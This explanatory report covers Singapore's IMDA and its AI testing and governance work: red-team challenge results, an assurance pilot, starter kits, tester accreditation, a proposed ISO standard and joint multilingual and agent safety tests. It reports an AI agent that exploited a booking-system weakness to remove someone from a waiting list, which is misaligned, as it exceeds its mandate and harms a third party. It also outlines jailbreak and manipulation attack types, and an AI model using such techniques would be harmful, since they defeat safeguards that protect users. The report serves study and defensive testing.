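| Changing how words are spelled or encoded | 22% | 53% |
| Using politeness, authority or local social norms | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46% | 47% |

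Regional-language applications did worse than English ones against three of the four types of attack, most clearly against unusual spellings and encodings, though for one of the three the difference was only about one percentage point. They did better than the English ones against appeals to politeness or authority. The gap was much larger in some individual cases. One participant needed 58 attempts to get data from an application in English but only one in Khmer.

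The applications were also inconsistent. The same prompt could fail once and succeed the next time, so one refusal is poor evidence that an application is secure. IMDA advises developers to repeat their tests and to test each language separately. It also recommends checks outside the language model. For example, a simulated vending machine sold drinks at prices participants had made up, because it accepted their claims about a discount. Fixed prices in the payment software would have prevented this.

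The success rates are weak evidence of how easily a real bank's chatbot could be attacked. Some of the simulated applications were weak by design, and one was told that it could trust its users completely. Participants had also received training in attack methods. They attempted the same seven tasks in two languages, so what they learned in one language may have helped them in the other.

### Testing applications in real use

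Between February and May 2025, the Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 16 of the applications were already live, at least for selected users. They included a chatbot for Changi Airport, a tool that screens job candidates and one that drafts emails for Standard Chartered's wealth managers.

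The testers had to examine the whole application, including the data and software around the language model. Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported by 13 of the 17 projects. At Changi Airport, the testing firm Guardrails AI invented different types of user and generated large numbers of questions they might ask. Most testers used a language model to judge the answers, but they needed people to check its judgments.

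#### Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital's application summarises patients' medical reports and recommends follow-up based on medical guidelines. A wrong fact could lead to the wrong care. Softserve, a testing firm, tested it on past patient records, which needed new labels before software could check the application's answers against them.

The first test compared the application's final output with an expert's version. A language model can score how well the two match, but an output with a good overall score may still contain a serious mistake. The foundation gives the example of a colonoscopy report, where a wrong number of polyps might make an otherwise good summary useless.

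Softserve therefore added two tests of the intermediate steps. One compared the facts the application had extracted with the correct facts. The other put those facts through the guideline's fixed decision tree to see which recommendation should follow. Ordinary scripts could run both tests, so Softserve relied less on a language model as judge.

The extra tests also help locate a fault. Suppose a report mentions three polyps. If the application extracts only two, it has misread the report. If it extracts all three but recommends the wrong follow-up, it has misapplied the guideline.

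IMDA and the foundation did not seek access to the test results, so the case shows how to test such an application but not how accurate this one was.

#### What the pilot could not show

Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, which is too few to find rare failures. If an application passes 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, would take about 92,000 prompts. In an essay for the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI gives a figure of about 10,000, but with that many prompts, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is only about 63%.

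The participants were also volunteers and probably took testing more seriously than most companies would. This would be a serious flaw in a survey of AI safety, but the foundation's stated aim was to learn how to test applications and help build a market for testing.

A harder problem is that each deployer chose which risks to test, so a company may overlook harms that fall on other people. The AI Verify Foundation argues, reasonably, that the right tests depend on the context. For example, a hospital should worry about wrong facts, while a recruiter should worry about unfair bias. Some participants rated every risk on a full list, which at least makes an omission easier to spot.

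The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, keeps most of these features. Testing firms still run the tests, and the results stay confidential unless the participants ask to share them. A company can also decline to have regulators involved, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). The sandbox seeks applications that would provide new lessons, such as AI agents, and the foundation has been working on partial funding for testers' fees. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it prevents customers from using the results to compare products.

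### The Starter Kits

Participants in the pilot wanted common standards for what to test and how. IMDA published a draft guide in May 2025 and consulted more than 60 companies on it. It published the final version, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, in January 2026. The kit is voluntary and covers five risks: false or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and prompts designed to defeat safeguards.

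A company first decides which risks apply and what result would be good enough. It then runs the tests and compares the results with that threshold. Setting the threshold first makes it harder to lower after a bad result.

The tests start with the application's output. To look for bias in a hiring tool, for instance, a company could change only the applicant's sex and see whether the recommendation changes. If the output is poor, the company tests individual components. For example, a chatbot that gives a wrong answer about company policy may have retrieved the wrong document or misread the right one. The kit also includes tests for excessive caution, because a chatbot could avoid leaking data by refusing every question, which would make it useless.

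IMDA does not set a universal threshold, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a chatbot for general enquiries. This reasoning does not rule out minimum thresholds for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, which would stop a company from choosing a standard that its product already meets.

IMDA released a second kit, for AI agents, on 14 October 2026. Google, Microsoft, Singtel and more than a dozen other companies advised on it, along with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the national body that tests and researches the safety of AI models. AsiaOne reported that the kit has four steps: identifying the risks, designing the tests, analysing the results and activity logs, and continuing to monitor and retest.

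In line with the agentic framework, testers examine the agent's steps as well as its result. They check which tools and information it used, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). In a recent incident, a user in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent exploited a weakness in the booking system to remove someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have missed this.

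### Accrediting the testers

The foundation announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 to help companies find competent outside testers. IMDA named the first five accredited firms in October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had also been testers in the pilot, and someone from Resaro had called for formal accreditation at the time.

The foundation checks a firm's technical skills against guidelines such as the Starter Kit for language-model applications. It also considers the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It covers specific testing skills, and IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed that an accredited firm may not be able to test every type of AI system.

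Accreditation applies to the testing firms, not to the products they examine. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification" that AI systems are completely safe. A test covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time. If a company later updates the tested application or connects it to another system, the result may no longer hold. The company remains responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

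## What part does IMDA play in international AI governance?

IMDA writes guides and builds tests that it hopes other governments will adopt, and it brings researchers and officials together to agree on methods. Its influence is clearest in Southeast Asia, where the regional AI guide has the same structure as IMDA's general framework, and among national AI safety institutes, which have used Singapore's tools in joint tests. It has much less influence over the companies that build the most capable models. Singapore's 2026 agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic do not guarantee it access to models before release.

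### Why Singapore works through tests and standards

Singapore trains no leading frontier model, so it depends on systems that foreign companies design. According to Lee, Teo said in September 2026 that no country could tackle AI safety alone. A week later, Tan Kiat How told a business forum that Singapore should become "exceptionally good" at turning AI into economic and social value rather than try to accumulate AI capacity. He compared this with finance, where Singapore became a hub without a large domestic market because foreign firms could operate there with confidence.

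According to *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026), Tan wanted countries to agree on how to evaluate models, when a result should trigger extra safeguards, and how to share information about serious incidents. He did not ask them to copy Singapore's rules. Common methods would also help companies, which could use the same test evidence in several countries. But a country that wants to attract AI companies has a reason to favour standards they find easy to meet.

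### Fitting AI Verify to American guidance

In October 2023, IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a "crosswalk", a table that matches parts of AI Verify to parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Both frameworks are voluntary. NIST's has four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (understand the system's context and possible effects), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (act on them). The crosswalk was meant to reduce costs for companies that use both, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk*.

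One row concerns Manage 3, which asks a company to manage risks and benefits from third parties, such as a supplier's model. NIST (2023) matches it to these parts of AI Verify:

| AI Verify entry | What the principle is about |
|---|---|
| Transparency 1.1 | Giving appropriate information to people the system affects |
| Reproducibility 3.13 | Being able to replicate the system and get consistent output |
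| Data governance 8.1–8.3 | The source and quality of data |
| Accountability 9.5 | Management oversight during development |

A company that has completed these AI Verify checks could reuse its answers and documents for Manage 3. The crosswalk leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because NIST's framework has no testing software to match them to. A company could still use AI Verify's fairness tests to compare a model's results across groups, a comparison NIST suggests.

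AI Verify's processes often match American guidance only loosely. A second crosswalk, NIST (2025), links AI Verify to NIST's guidance on generative AI. It matches one AI Verify process, Accountability 9.10.1, to 19 actions in that guidance, so completing the process once is unlikely to show that a company has taken all 19.

The crosswalks make AI Verify more useful to companies with American customers, but they are weak evidence that Singapore has influenced American policy. Neither country had to change its framework to publish one, and NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists similar crosswalks for Japanese and Korean guidance.

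### A proposed international standard

Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. ISO and IEC are international bodies through which national standards organisations agree on shared technical standards. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the standard is the first of its kind and builds on AI Verify and the Starter Kit for language-model applications.

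The proposal, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, published by the British standards body BSI, responds to the difficulty of comparing results from testers who work in different ways. The standard would define terms and give requirements and guidance on what a test should cover and how to interpret and document the results. It would apply to both benchmarking and red teaming.

It would not specify quantities such as a minimum number of prompts, so two testers could follow the same method and still differ greatly in their chance of finding a rare failure. Its red teaming guidance would cover only attacks made through prompts, not data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. It is also limited to systems that take in and produce text.

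The project began on 12 September 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, a page from the German standards body DIN. In June 2026, ISO still listed it at stage 20.00, early in development, although a working group had prepared a draft. The planned document is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects that are still developing, and national bodies must approve it before publication.

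Singapore hosted the responsible committee's meeting in April 2026, which was due to bring together more than 250 experts. The proposal names Moonshot and the safety institutes' joint tests as examples of current practice, which is better evidence of Singapore's influence than hosting the meeting. Other organisations are also shaping the text, including MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark. If the published version keeps methods that Singapore developed, testers in other countries may use them without dealing with IMDA.

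### Southeast Asia and other small states

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) launched its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. IMDA led the drafting, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. Like IMDA's general framework, the guide is voluntary and has sections on internal governance, human involvement, operations and communication. It also uses the framework's three options for human involvement (ASEAN, 2024). The law firm Linklaters found in *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance* that the two documents share core components.

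The ASEAN guide adds recommendations for governments, such as training workers and funding research. It also proposes a regional working group on AI governance. ASEAN set up the group in March 2024, and IMDA chairs it.

That group wrote the guide's generative AI supplement, published in January 2025. In *Singapore: Launch of Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, the law firm Baker McKenzie describes the supplement's nine policy recommendations as generally similar to those in IMDA's 2024 framework. Project Moonshot is one of the supplement's four case studies, alongside Vietnamese and Thai language models and a programme at the consulting firm Accenture (ASEAN, 2025).

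This is the best evidence of IMDA's influence on other governments' documents, though IMDA led the work on both texts and ASEAN's members could endorse them without changing any law. The US-ASEAN Business Council argues in *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* that the guide's effect will depend on how closely members follow it in their national strategies. At least one member, Vietnam, has since gone beyond voluntary guidance by passing an AI law in December 2025.

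Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027. According to AsiaOne, Jasmin Lau told Parliament that Singapore intends to strengthen the region's ability to test AI, and to promote international standards and common testing tools for agents. Smaller governments could use such tools to check agents without designing every test themselves. Their use of the tools on systems they buy or regulate will be a better measure of success than another regional declaration.

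IMDA also worked with Rwanda on the AI Playbook for Small States, which Singapore and Rwanda launched at the United Nations in September 2024. The playbook collects small states' experience carrying out AI policies, so that governments with few specialists can learn from one another.

### The Singapore AI Safety Institute and its joint tests

Singapore named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI Safety Institute in May 2024. The institute works closely with IMDA. Lee Wan Sie and Vanessa Wilfred of IMDA, for example, contributed to its multilingual test.

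At the Seoul AI summit that month, Singapore joined nine other governments and the European Union in supporting a network of such institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Teo presented the Global AI Assurance Pilot and a joint testing report with Japan.

#### Ten languages

Singapore's institute led a test of whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which covered two open-weight models that others can download and run, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

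The participating institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. They produced more than 6,000 new translations by human and machine translation, which native speakers checked. Singapore ran the prompts on Moonshot, and a third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Human annotators from the institutes then checked the judgments and overruled the model where they disagreed.

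On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The report does not show which model was which. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, by no more than about 10–15%. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model answered only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, English did about 8% worse than the best other language for one model and 14% worse for the other.

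The test also showed the risk of using a language model as a judge. The judge's ratings differed from the human annotators' on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones. The tested model often gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a professional. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

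The percentages are only rough indications, because they come from a single run in each language and most languages had few annotators. Some translations kept foreign names or cultural references, which may have affected the answers. Canada's institute also found that one prompt meant to test copyright infringement did not work in Canada, where the copyright on T.S. Eliot's poems had expired. The tests used two older models, so the results don't show how today's leading systems behave.

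The exercise is stronger evidence of Singapore's influence on testing methods. Singapore's institute led the analysis, built the scoring tools and wrote the annotation guide, and institutes elsewhere used the tools and guide. Australia and Japan also ran their own tests in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese to see whether a different computing setup would affect the results.

However, shared tools do not give every participant an equal say. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. Kenya's annotators could identify problems in Kiswahili, but they worked on results that Singapore had produced. To check a model independently, a country would also need access to it and the ability to design its own tests.

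#### AI agents

The network's next joint test examined AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the institutes tested in nine languages and used two language models as judges instead of one, as another check on each judgment. France and South Korea ran their own variations.

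That exercise suggested that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them, which a test containing only malicious prompts would miss. Singapore and South Korea therefore ran a further test with 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding and web navigation. The test, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), focused on whether agents recognise sensitive data, such as passwords, and consider who will receive it.

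### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has also tried to get researchers from rival countries to agree on what AI safety research should tackle first. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore for the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, an annual forum that IMDA set up.

A planning committee of eight researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. The participants commented in writing and in person, and the writers revised the text over several rounds to reflect points of broad agreement. The result, by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, covers three areas:

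- Risk assessment means measuring how likely and how severe a harm could be.
- Development means specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly and checking that it does so.
- Control means monitoring a system after release and intervening when necessary.

The American participants included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Chinese participants included researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Song and colleagues argue that rivals can share some safety research without losing much of their advantage, as Boeing and Airbus share aviation safety information.

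The second meeting, in May 2026, led to an updated report with contributors from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. This area includes research on responding to incidents and patching software faster. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, such as giving them as few permissions as possible, keeping records of their actions and being able to interrupt them. The contributors included staff from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

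IMDA staff helped coordinate the writing of both reports, and one staff member sat on the 2026 steering committee. Bringing these researchers together is an achievement when their countries compete over AI, but it does not commit either government to anything. The 2025 contributors took part as individuals, and neither report lists anyone from a US federal agency. Funding for the proposed research, or a developer's adoption of the agent principles, would be better evidence of influence than the list of contributors.

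In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues also go further than IMDA's voluntary frameworks on one point. They argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that more research and better guidance would not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers to use those methods.

### Agreements with governments and AI companies

Singapore has joined several international agreements and initiatives that cover AI. Its Digital Economy Partnership Agreement with Chile and New Zealand, signed in 2020, encourages the parties to promote ethical AI governance frameworks. That year, Singapore also became a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. In November 2024, it signed agreements on AI safety cooperation with the UK and the EU's AI Office. In September 2026, it joined more than 20 countries in backing a call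 for control of frontier AI. These commitments provide little evidence of whether Singapore has influenced other countries' policies.

A government cannot test a model before release unless the developer provides access, and IMDA's agreements with companies concern this problem. IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft on 12 June 2026 to develop ways of testing models, including their safety in different languages, and to exchange information on governance. According to Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, the two will "explore ways" to gain access to frontier models for testing, but Lee reports no promise of access to a particular model or by a particular date. Microsoft has its own models and offers others from OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud service, but offering released models to customers does not by itself give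 a government access to unreleased ones.

MDDI, not IMDA, signed the agreement with Anthropic on 14 October 2026. It provides for technical exchanges with Singapore's AI safety institutions on testing standards and incident response, according to Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt*. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is a major investor in Anthropic.

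Koh (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of Asia-Pacific policy, said Singapore does not receive priority access to the company's unreleased models. Organisations in Singapore can apply to Anthropic's cyber verification programme, like those elsewhere. The agreement may help Singapore design better tests, but it gives the government no right to run them on a new Claude model before its public release.
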